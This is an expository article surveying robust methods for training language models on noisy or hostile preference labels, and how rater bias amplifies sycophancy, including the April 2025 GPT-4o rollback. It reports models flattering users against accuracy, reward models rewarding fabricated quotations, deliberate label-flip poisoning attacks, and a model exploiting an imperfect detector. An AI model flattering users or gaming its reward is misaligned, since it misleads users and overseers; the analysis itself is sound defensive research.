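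The analyst must supply an upper limit ε on the probability that an observation is wrong. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), an earlier version of the article, distinguishes contaminated sampling, in which errors occur independently of the true values, from corrupted sampling, in which errors may be selective, for example by affecting mostly people with high incomes. Suppose 30 percent of survey answers are "yes" and up to 10 percent of answers are wrong (ε = 0.10). Under contaminated sampling, the true share lies between (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 and 0.30/0.90, or 22 and 33 percent. Under corrupted sampling, it lies between 20 and 40 percent.

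They also derive limits for the mean, which has a breakdown point of zero. Under contaminated sampling, discarding the highest fraction ε of the data gives the lowest possible mean, and discarding the lowest fraction ε gives the highest. The ten patients in the 1905 sleep trial had a mean difference of 1.58 hours. If one reading in ten may be wrong, and ignoring sampling error, the true mean lies between 1.24 hours (without the highest reading, 4.6) and 1.76 hours (without the lowest, 0.0). Under corrupted sampling, the bad reading may have replaced any value, so the analyst also needs to know the range of possible values. If no difference can exceed 5 hours in either direction, the limits are 0.62 and 2.08 hours.

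These finite limits are consistent with the mean's breakdown point. Before anyone has seen the data, a breakdown analysis calculates how far bad readings could move the estimate, so it must allow for a clerk typing 46 instead of 4.6. No one made that error in this sample, and Horowitz and Manski ask only which true values are compatible with the data that arrived.

A range can be too wide to settle a practical question. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies the approach to a medical trial in which some outcomes are unusable and the researchers know which ones. Suppose 10 percent are unusable in each group, and among the rest the treatment succeeds in 60 percent of patients and the control in 50 percent. The true effect is −1 percentage point if every unusable outcome was a failure under treatment and a success under control, and +19 points in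 the opposite case. With 5 percent unusable, the range is 4.5 to 14.5 points, and the treatment is better in every case. Recruiting more patients does not narrow either range unless it also reduces the unusable share.

The range of possible values for the true median depends on ε, the largest share of readings assumed to be corrupted. For the readings shifted by 0.5, allowing for 20 percent corruption gives a range of about −0.02 to 1.02, which only just includes the correct value of 0. Allowing for 10 percent gives 0.25 to 0.75, which excludes it. If every reading may be wrong, ε is 1 and the range contains every possible value.

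### Putting the structural error into the model

An analyst who suspects a particular structural error can enlarge the model to allow errors of that kind up to size M, then judge every estimator by how it performs across the larger model. Armstrong describes this as the common approach of several branches of statistics that developed largely apart. In Huber's contamination model, for example, M is the fraction of bad data, and for the faulty scale it would be a number of grams.

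When the estimate is approximately normal, a simple 95 percent interval is

estimate ± (worst-case bias + 1.96 × standard error)

If a scale may be wrong by up to 5 grams, the margin of error for the mean of ten readings is 5 + 1.96 × 0.06, or about 5.1 grams. Taking a thousand readings reduces it only to 5.01 grams.

In other problems the analyst can trade bias against variance. The false jump in Armstrong's simulation arose because straight lines fitted a curve badly over a wide range. Using only data near the cutoff reduces this bias, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, but it increases the variance because there are fewer observations. A researcher who assumes a limit on how sharply the true relationship bends can calculate the largest possible bias for each width of the data range, then choose the width with the best worst-case performance. For a standard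 version of this method, the correct 95 percent interval extends 2.18 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. Researchers who ignore the bias and use 1.96 get 92.1 percent coverage.

This modest correction is valid only if M is large enough, and the data generally cannot confirm that it is. Armstrong explains that tests of a model can often give a lower limit on M but not an upper one. If two scales disagree by 4 grams about the same object, at least one of them is wrong by 2 grams or more, but agreement sets no upper limit on their errors, as with the early measurements of the speed of light. The same is true of placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect where there should be none, such as a jump at a score where no programme begins. Finding an effect shows that the method is biased, but finding none doesn't rule out bias at the real cutoff.

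Some researchers set an upper limit by assuming, for example, that the variables they did not measure matter no more than those they did. Armstrong also suggests reporting the result for a range of values of M. Readers can then see how large the structural error would have to be to overturn the conclusion, and judge whether an error of that size is plausible given what they know about the instrument or the programme.

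## Training on preference labels with random or hostile flips

A rater can flip a preference label by clicking the wrong button or by mislabeling on purpose. If such flips affect a limited share of the labels, they fit the contamination model. Since 2024, several groups have adapted ideas from robust statistics to deal with them. Most of this work concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafael Rafailov and five co-authors introduced in 2023.

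### How DPO learns from a label

RLHF first trains a reward model and then trains the language model against its scores. DPO combines the two stages, using a formula for the language model that the second stage would produce if it worked perfectly. For a prompt x, an answer y and a score r,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model writes y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before this training. β sets the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

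r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

A language model's own probabilities therefore imply a score for every answer, and the score is high if training has made the answer more likely. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. The recorded winner w leads the loser l by

h = β log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x))

Under the Bradley–Terry model the recorded label has probability σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability:

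L(h) = −log σ(h)

Training adjusts the language model to minimize the average loss over all labels. Each label pushes its winner's lead, h, upwards with a force of σ(−h), the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. The force is 0.5 when the answers are level, 0.05 when the winner leads by 3 points, and 0.95 when it trails by 3.

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the reward margin between two responses never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so DPO limits each label's influence on that margin, much as Huber's loss limits the influence of each data point. But the labels that contradict the model most still have the most influence, including flipped labels on clear-cut pairs.

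### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips every label with the same probability ε, the flip rate. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p*. A recorded label favours A if the rater chose A and the label survived, or if the rater chose B and the label flipped:

p = (1 − ε)p* + ε(1 − p*) = (1 − 2ε)p* + ε

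Subtracting one half from both sides gives p − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p* − ½). As long as ε is below one half, random flips therefore shrink a majority but do not reverse it. At a flip rate of 40 percent, a clean majority of 73 percent becomes 55 percent, and the fitted lead falls from 1 point to 0.19.

Ordinary training already works despite many random flips. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies a simplified setting in which examples with opposite preferences form two clusters. If the clusters are well separated and the data set is large, the error on new pairs stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half. At one half, the expected error is the same as for random guessing.

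To undo the shrinkage, start with the average loss that clean labels would give on this pair, where h is now A's lead:

p*L(h) + (1 − p*)L(−h)

The flip equation gives p* = (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so this average equals

[(p − ε)L(h) + (1 − p − ε)L(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

The developer sees only recorded labels, which favour A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. To split the expression between them, write p − ε as p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε, and 1 − p − ε as (1 − p)(1 − ε) − pε. Collecting the terms multiplied by p gives the corrected loss for a label that favours A:

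L̂(h) = [(1 − ε)L(h) − εL(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

A label that favours B gets the same loss with −h in place of h. The corrected loss is unbiased, meaning its average over random flips equals the loss on the clean label. A clean label for A flips with probability ε, so in the average L(h) has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is 1, and the two L(−h) terms cancel.

Because L(−h) = L(h) + h, the corrected loss also equals L(h) − εh/(1 − 2ε). The correction adds a constant pull of ε/(1 − 2ε) towards every recorded winner, including the false ones. These pulls restore the lost margin on average because true winners outnumber false ones, but they also magnify the noise.

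| Flip rate ε | Recorded share for A (clean share 73%) | Extra pull per label | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 64% | 0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 59% | 0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 55% | 2.0 | 25 times |
| 45% | 52% | 4.5 | 100 times |
| 49% | 50.5% | 24.5 | 2,500 times |

The last column uses a bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for a simple class of language models. The error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so matching the accuracy of clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

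At a flip rate of exactly one half, the labels split evenly on average whatever the raters prefer, so they contain no information about preferences. Above one half, the labels are informative again, but they tend to favor the response that raters like less. If 73 percent of clean labels favor a response and the flip rate is 30 percent, the expected split is the same as if 27 percent favored it and the flip rate were 70 percent. The labels alone can't distinguish these cases, so the developer assumes that most labels are right.

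*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested flip rates below and above 50 percent. Its method trains against the least favourable preference probability within a set distance of the recorded one, which makes the language model less confident when raters are divided. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the method's most cautious setting won 27 percent of comparisons with the data set's preferred answers, and DPO won 28 percent. With 60 percent flipped, it won 24 percent and DPO won 22 percent. The cautious setting reduced the damage when most labels were wrong, but the method still could not detect that they were wrong.

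The corrected loss also needs a value for the flip rate ε, which cannot be estimated from the labels on a single pair. If 60 percent of the recorded labels favor one response, the clean share could be 60 percent with no flips, or 75 percent with 30 percent of labels flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues assume ε is known in their proofs and choose it in practice by trying several values on held-out data.

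For a single pair with many labels, a wrong value of ε below one half changes the size of the lead but not which answer is ahead, because the correction only stretches the distance from 50 percent. For the same reason, the correction cannot restore the original order when hostile raters have reversed a close result. In the earlier example, a hostile 5 percent of raters cut A's share from 52 to 49.4 percent, and correcting for a 5 percent flip rate moves it to 49.3 percent.

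The correction worked well when flips were random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true scores. They kept only pairs with clearly different scores, used 10,000 for training, and flipped 40 percent of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the corrected loss had an average score of 0.99, the same as one trained with DPO on clean labels. DPO on the flipped labels produced an average of 0.88.

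Conservative DPO, an older remedy, scored 0.83. It uses the weighted sum (1 − ε)L(h) + εL(−h), which shrinks the leads further instead of restoring them.

The true flip rate in Anthropic's widely used data set of helpful and harmless dialogues is unknown. With an assumed rate of 10 percent, the corrected loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the starting model by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for DPO.

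### Limiting the pull of suspicious labels

A developer who does not know the flip rate can instead reduce the influence of labels that look wrong. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) does this with a method similar to a trimmed mean. It chooses the reward and a fraction 1 − ε of the labels together, so that those labels are as probable as possible, and ignores the rest.

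Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every label but allow each one its own error term δ. The probability of a label becomes σ(h + δ), and training adds a penalty of λ|δ|, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The penalty keeps most of the δ terms at exactly zero, so the method treats corrupted labels as rare outliers. The best value for each label is

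δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − h, 0}

If the winner's lead is below log(1/λ − 1), δ makes up the difference. The label then has probability 1 − λ, and the loss gradient with respect to the lead has magnitude λ, however badly the label contradicts the model. The method is therefore a Huber-type M-estimator that limits this magnitude to λ, whereas DPO limits it to 1.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) propose Hölder-DPO in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. The method is what statisticians call redescending, meaning that the influence of extreme labels falls to zero, as Hampel proposed for outlying readings. It multiplies a flipped label's ordinary influence by σ(h)^γ, where γ is a tuning constant, usually 2. They also prove that DPO, the corrected loss and three related methods are not redescending.

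The table compares the pull of a single label under each method. For Hölder-DPO it gives the ordinary pull multiplied by σ(h)².

| Recorded winner's lead h | DPO | Corrected loss, ε = 20% | Capped pull, λ = 0.5 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.50 | Below 0.0001 |

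Limiting the influence of individual labels biases the fit when the labels are clean. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even careful raters sometimes choose the weaker answer, and a capped loss gives less weight to these choices as well as to mistakes. It therefore overestimates the better answer's lead. With λ = 0.5 and a true lead of 1 point, the capped loss fits a lead of 1.49 on clean labels.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee than Huber's. If s of the n labels are corrupted, their bound on the squared error contains a term proportional to s/n. As the data set grows, this term vanishes if the corrupted share shrinks toward zero, but it remains if the share stays fixed at, say, 5 percent.

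Their robot experiments show how much it matters which labels are flipped. They trained simulated robots to walk and run from preference labels, and in one test flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in quality. With about 6 percent of labels flipped, a four-legged robot earned 88 percent of the reward it could earn with perfect feedback under the standard loss, and 92 percent under the robust loss. With about 25 percent flipped, these figures fell to 21 and 26 percent. DPO on the film reviews held up far better with 40 percent of labels flipped at random.

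For language, they trained Llama-2-7B on two data sets without flipping any labels. Their version of DPO beat the starting model in 64 percent of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogues and 62 percent on summaries of Reddit posts. Ordinary DPO beat it in 60 percent and 58 percent. With 800 test prompts per task, these gaps could partly be due to chance.

Fujisawa and colleagues flipped up to 40 percent of labels at random. With 40 percent flipped, Hölder-DPO raised the win rate on a multilingual dialogue data set from 58 to 63 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60 to 65 percent for a 12-billion-parameter model. It also found nearly all the flipped labels in a version of Anthropic's data in which GPT-4 had written the preferred answers.

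That version suits the method's main assumption, that a model with the right preferences would give flipped labels almost no probability. The assumption is plausible when one answer is plainly better, but it fails for close pairs, because a flipped label on a pair with a 1-point lead still has a probability of 27 percent.

Hölder-DPO also estimates the flip rate. It put the rate at about 25 percent on Anthropic's original dialogues, whereas Bukharin and colleagues classified only 1.2 percent of the labels in that data set as outliers. The two figures differ so much because each depends on its method's assumptions and tuning. When the true rate in the film-review test was 40 percent, raising γ from 2 to 8 moved the Hölder-DPO estimate from 24 to 44 percent.

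Many of the labels that Hölder-DPO removed from the original dialogues were for harmful requests where both answers gave the requested information. Raters had ranked such pairs inconsistently, perhaps because neither answer was acceptable. Every training method in the comparison did better with these labels removed, but that does not show that a quarter of the raters' choices were mistakes.

### Flips that depend on the example

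Raters probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when both answers are long. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate ε_x. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the loss

−log[(1 − ε_x)σ(h) + ε_x σ(−h)]

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded label, accounting for flips. A label has no effect when the flip probability ε_x is one half. When ε_x is higher, training moves the model towards the response recorded as the loser.

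A small statistical model predicts ε_x from the answers' lengths, how predictable they are under the language model, and their implied scores. Training alternates between updating this flip model and updating the language model.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a formula of the same kind. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on unflipped test labels from UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers.

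| Labels flipped | DPO | Corrected loss | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% | 71% |

The simulation flipped the labels of all pairs that scored above a threshold, and only those pairs. Every label above the threshold was therefore wrong, although most labels in the data set were right. Correcting the loss with a single flip rate cannot fix this pattern, and at a 40 percent flip rate the corrected loss did worse than DPO. FA-DPO succeeded because it could use the answers' features to locate the flips.

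Real flips may not follow the assumed formula. FA-DPO's guarantee requires an accurate flip model, and the proof that the flip model converges requires the right preferences. Many combinations of preference and flip rate can produce the same recorded share of labels favoring an answer, so separating the two depends on the assumed formula. On UltraFeedback's original labels, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO, but both methods' written answers won about 67 percent of comparisons.

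The flip model also uses only the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference in length, not which answer is longer, so it can describe raters who make more mistakes on long answers but not raters who favour them.

### Removing the labels that could do most harm

A hostile rater can choose which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents Trim-K, a method that protects against up to K flips, whichever labels the rater chooses. Trim-K removes the K pairs whose reversal would change training most, without trying to find out which labels were flipped.

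The analysis covers log-linear models, in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed numerical features of each answer. Let v be the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. The gradient, which determines the next training step, is −βσ(−h)v for the original label and βσ(h)v for the flipped one. Because σ(h) + σ(−h) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly

βv

The developer can therefore calculate the size of the change, s = β‖v‖, before training starts. Like leverage in regression, s does not depend on the label, so an attacker cannot disguise a high-impact pair by flipping its label.

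The comparison point is the gradient that DPO would compute from all N original labels. Yang and colleagues split the distance from it into two parts. Trimming causes a bias even if nobody attacks, because the remaining pairs may teach something different from the full set. The other part comes from flipped labels that survive the trimming. If S is the sum of the K largest scores and δ now stands for the largest score among the remaining pairs, then

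distance ≤ (Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term bounds the trimming bias, and the second bounds the effect of the surviving flips. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.5, and K is 100. The trimming term is then 0.25 and the surviving-flip term is 0.06, for a total of 0.31.

Without trimming, the same attacker could move the average gradient by at most S/N, or 0.20. The bound for Trim-K is always larger than S/N, so it does not by itself show that trimming helps. Trimming helps if its actual bias is well below the worst case, which happens when the model would have learned much the same from the removed pairs as from the others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee cannot be used to rank competing methods.

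The bound on the gradient gives a bound on the trained model. The distance between the two sets of weights is at most the gradient bound divided by a measure of the loss's curvature, as long as training stays within a limited region. If the curvature is small, the guarantee is weak. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights increases the curvature but adds its own bias.

The experiments used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a data set based on Reddit, with 30 percent of the labels flipped. They measured success by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, where zero means an exact match.

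| Attack | Comparison method | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|
| Flips concentrated on the highest-scoring pairs | 0.155 (DPO) | 0.018 |
| Flips chosen to steer training towards a particular model | 0.130 (DPO with a penalty) | 0.118 (with the same penalty) |

Trim-K is best suited to the first attack, because that attack concentrates on the pairs the method removes. Against the second, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9 percent. A version that gives high-scoring pairs less weight instead of deleting them brought the divergence to 0.064 under the first attack and 0.123 under the second.

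The developer must also choose K. If K is smaller than the number of flips, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, the method throws away good labels. In further tests with smaller attacks, the defence sometimes did more damage than it prevented.

### What the methods count as clean

Methods designed to tolerate flipped labels can recover much of the performance that training on unflipped labels would have given, and in some tests nearly all of it, with up to 40 percent of labels flipped. Most of the evidence comes from flips that researchers added themselves and from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Random flips are the easiest to handle. Flips concentrated on particular pairs do more damage, and a defence works well against them only if its assumptions match the pattern of flips.

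Each guarantee concerns how far the result can be from a standard based on clean labels. For Trim-K, the standard is the model that the unflipped labels would have produced. Chowdhury et al. and Bukharin et al. instead use a true reward, which they define as the scores that generate the clean labels through the Bradley–Terry model. If careful raters all reward a confident tone, this true reward includes their preference for that tone.

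Xu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that noise usually "stems from external factors rather than inherent errors in human decisions." In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) train robots with up to 30 percent of labels corrupted, and likewise separate corruption from the ordinary ambiguity that the Bradley–Terry model allows. Kim and colleagues call the true preference distribution "an idealized and inaccessible object in practice", and their main experiment treats an existing reward model's preferences as the truth.

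The total error has a simple upper limit:

distance from the wanted model ≤ distance from the clean-label model + distance between the clean-label model and the wanted one

Robust training can reduce the first distance on the right, but its guarantees do not limit the second. In the earlier example, every rater favored a confident tone, so the worse answer, B, came out ahead and A received 27 percent of the clean labels. Randomly flipping a fifth of the labels raises A's share to 36 percent. With enough data and the right flip rate, the corrected loss brings A's share back to 27 percent and restores B's undeserved one-point lead.

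## Preference labels that share a bias toward flattery and length

Robust training preserves any preference for flattery that careful raters share. The harm depends on how strongly real raters prefer flattery and how that preference affects the trained model.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so counting every agreeable answer overstates the problem.

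### The bias in real labels

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this bias in the company's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or less assertive, then fitted a model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from an answer's log-odds of being chosen. The model correctly predicted 71 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though truthfulness helped too. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which is a lead of about 0.24 on the Bradley–Terry scale and enough to reverse only close comparisons.

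The bias toward sycophantic answers was larger where the truth was hard to recognize. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and paired truthful answers with convincing sycophantic ones that endorsed the misconception. The test was severe, because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's belief, so a wish to be flattered cannot explain their errors.

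Later audits found a weaker and less uniform bias. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference data sets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished deserved from undeserved agreement. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority of human judges 92 percent of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the claim more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

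| Data set | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in the first two data sets and 52 percent in the third. Much of the agreement with users was deserved. But voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models, favoured agreement even more strongly when a user's moral claim was wrong. Annotators for Community Alignment, which recruits people in five countries to study diverse values, leaned slightly the other way. The bias seems to depend on who the raters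 are and what they are asked to do. These figures describe only the labels, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on them.

Raters also favour long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collected the published evidence on this and related biases. An AI annotator told to favour longer answers reproduced 57 percent of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and 58 percent in another data set, PRISM. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more information. Two methods for removing the influence of length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

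In one experiment, reward models also scored otherwise identical answers higher when the answers ended with a higher stated confidence. An audit of one widely used reward model found that it gave higher scores for triple spaces between words and for a fabricated quotation from a named official.

### A majority for the wrong answer

A shared bias is most harmful when it gives the wrong answer a majority. Suppose 100 raters compare a flattering wrong answer with a candid correct one, and 70 choose the flattering answer. Ordinary training then gives the wrong answer a lead of log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85 points.

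A developer who assumes that 20 percent of the labels are random flips would infer a clean preference of

(0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.50/0.60 = 0.83

This nearly doubles the wrong answer's lead, to 1.61 points. If a fifth of the clicks really were slips, 83 percent would be a correct estimate of what the raters prefer, but it would still move the reward model further from the correct answer.

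Trimming does more damage, because votes for the minority choice always fit worse. Discarding the 20 labels that fit worst removes 20 of the 30 votes for the candid answer, which leaves 70 votes against 10. Discarding 30 labels removes all the votes for the candid answer.

| Method | Fitted share for the flattering answer | Its lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70% | 0.85 |
| Capped pull, λ = 0.5 | 79% | 1.30 |
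| Flip correction, ε = 20% | 83% | 1.61 |
| Trimming the worst-fitting 20% | 87.5% | 1.95 |
| Trimming the worst-fitting 30% | 100% | No limit |

Collecting several votes per pair has a similar effect. If each rater independently chooses the flattering answer 70 percent of the time, a majority of five raters chooses it 84 percent of the time.

All these methods treat disagreement with the majority as a sign of error. The contamination model could describe this case only with a very large ε. If unbiased raters would choose the candid answer 73 percent of the time, at least 59 percent of the labels must be bad to bring that answer's share down to 30 percent.

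### How training magnifies a biased score

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a biased reward makes a language model more sycophantic. They use the same formula for an ideally trained model as the derivation of DPO, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and scales the results to add up to 1. Write κ (kappa) for 1/β, the strength of the optimization. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The trained model's rate of sycophantic answers is E[A · e^(κr)] / Z, where E averages over the starting model's answers and Z is the average of e^(κr). Subtracting the starting rate, E[A], gives

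change in sycophancy = Cov(A, e^(κr)) / Z

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when the starting model's sycophantic answers have a higher average value of e^(κr) than its corrections. If p is the starting rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages for sycophantic answers and corrections, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

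The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model gives both kinds of answer equally often, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind.

The table applies this result to the example in which 70 of 100 votes go to the flattering answer. It assumes that the starting model flatters 30 percent of the time and that every flattering answer has the same lead over every candid one.

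| Optimization strength κ | Ordinary training | After flip correction | After trimming 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 68% | 75% |
| 2 | 70% | 91% | 95% |
| 3 | 84% | 98% | 99% |

With enough optimization, the model flatters users more often than the raters chose flattery. The two robust methods get there sooner.

When optimization is weak, sycophancy rises if sycophantic answers score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in average score to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the difference has the same sign as the log-odds that a label favours the sycophantic answer, averaged over pairs of one sycophantic answer and one correction.

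Very weak optimization can make flattery less common even when flattery wins most comparisons. Suppose four in five flattering answers each beat the correction 70 percent of the time, and the rest are so absurd that they win only 2 percent of the time. Flattery wins 56 percent of the comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.10, so very weak optimization slightly reduces it. Stronger optimization removes most of the absurd answers and makes the other flattering answers more common. At κ = 1, the rate of flattery rises from 30 to 45 percent.

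These theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimization. Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models meet the condition, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three open reward models trained on human preferences. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

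They then had a separate language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others, which matches the theory's prediction. The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain because different instructions produced the two sets of answers, so some of the difference in scores may reflect an encouraging style. The experiment also did not control for length.

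Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will favour answers that repeat it. The large gap for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, but the data sets differ in many other ways, and nobody has isolated this cause.

### Penalizing agreement

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

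λ = max{0, (1/κ) log(m₁/m₀)}

In the example, λ is 0.85, equal to the flattering answer's lead, and the trained model flatters 30 percent of the time, as it did at the start, so the penalty does not remove the sycophancy that was there before training. Among all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the trained model is the closest, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to what uncorrected training would have produced.

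It also requires information that the preference labels lack. The developer must know which prompts contain a false belief and have a detector that recognizes when an answer endorses that belief, even if only by omission. A language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved the result but did not train a model this way. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose the best of several answers.

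### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A change in the feedback signal appears to have contributed to sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Shifting weight from the primary signal to the new one can be enough to favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The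 flattering answer gets the higher total reward if the thumbs signal has more than a third of the total weight.

The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in a live comparison liked the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reaction. The live comparison measured thumbs ratings and user preferences, so it shared the bias of the new training signal and was weak evidence that the model was not flattering users.

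By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user metrics look good.

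This explanation was an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including some to memory and to how current the model's data were, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal.

### Other sources of sycophancy

Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After training on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

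This is consistent with the covariance condition, under which training can increase or decrease sycophancy. It does not show how much earlier preference labels contributed indirectly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that for Tülu 3, one of the three families, GPT-4o wrote some of the example answers and rated many of the answer pairs. Habits that GPT-4o acquired from its own preference training could therefore have passed to Tülu 3 before Tülu 3's preference stage began.

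When a single AI judge rates every answer, any bias in its instructions affects all the labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading instructions for desirable values such as supportiveness and empathy. The judge's instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, against each set of instructions and a version of it that favoured the opposite value.

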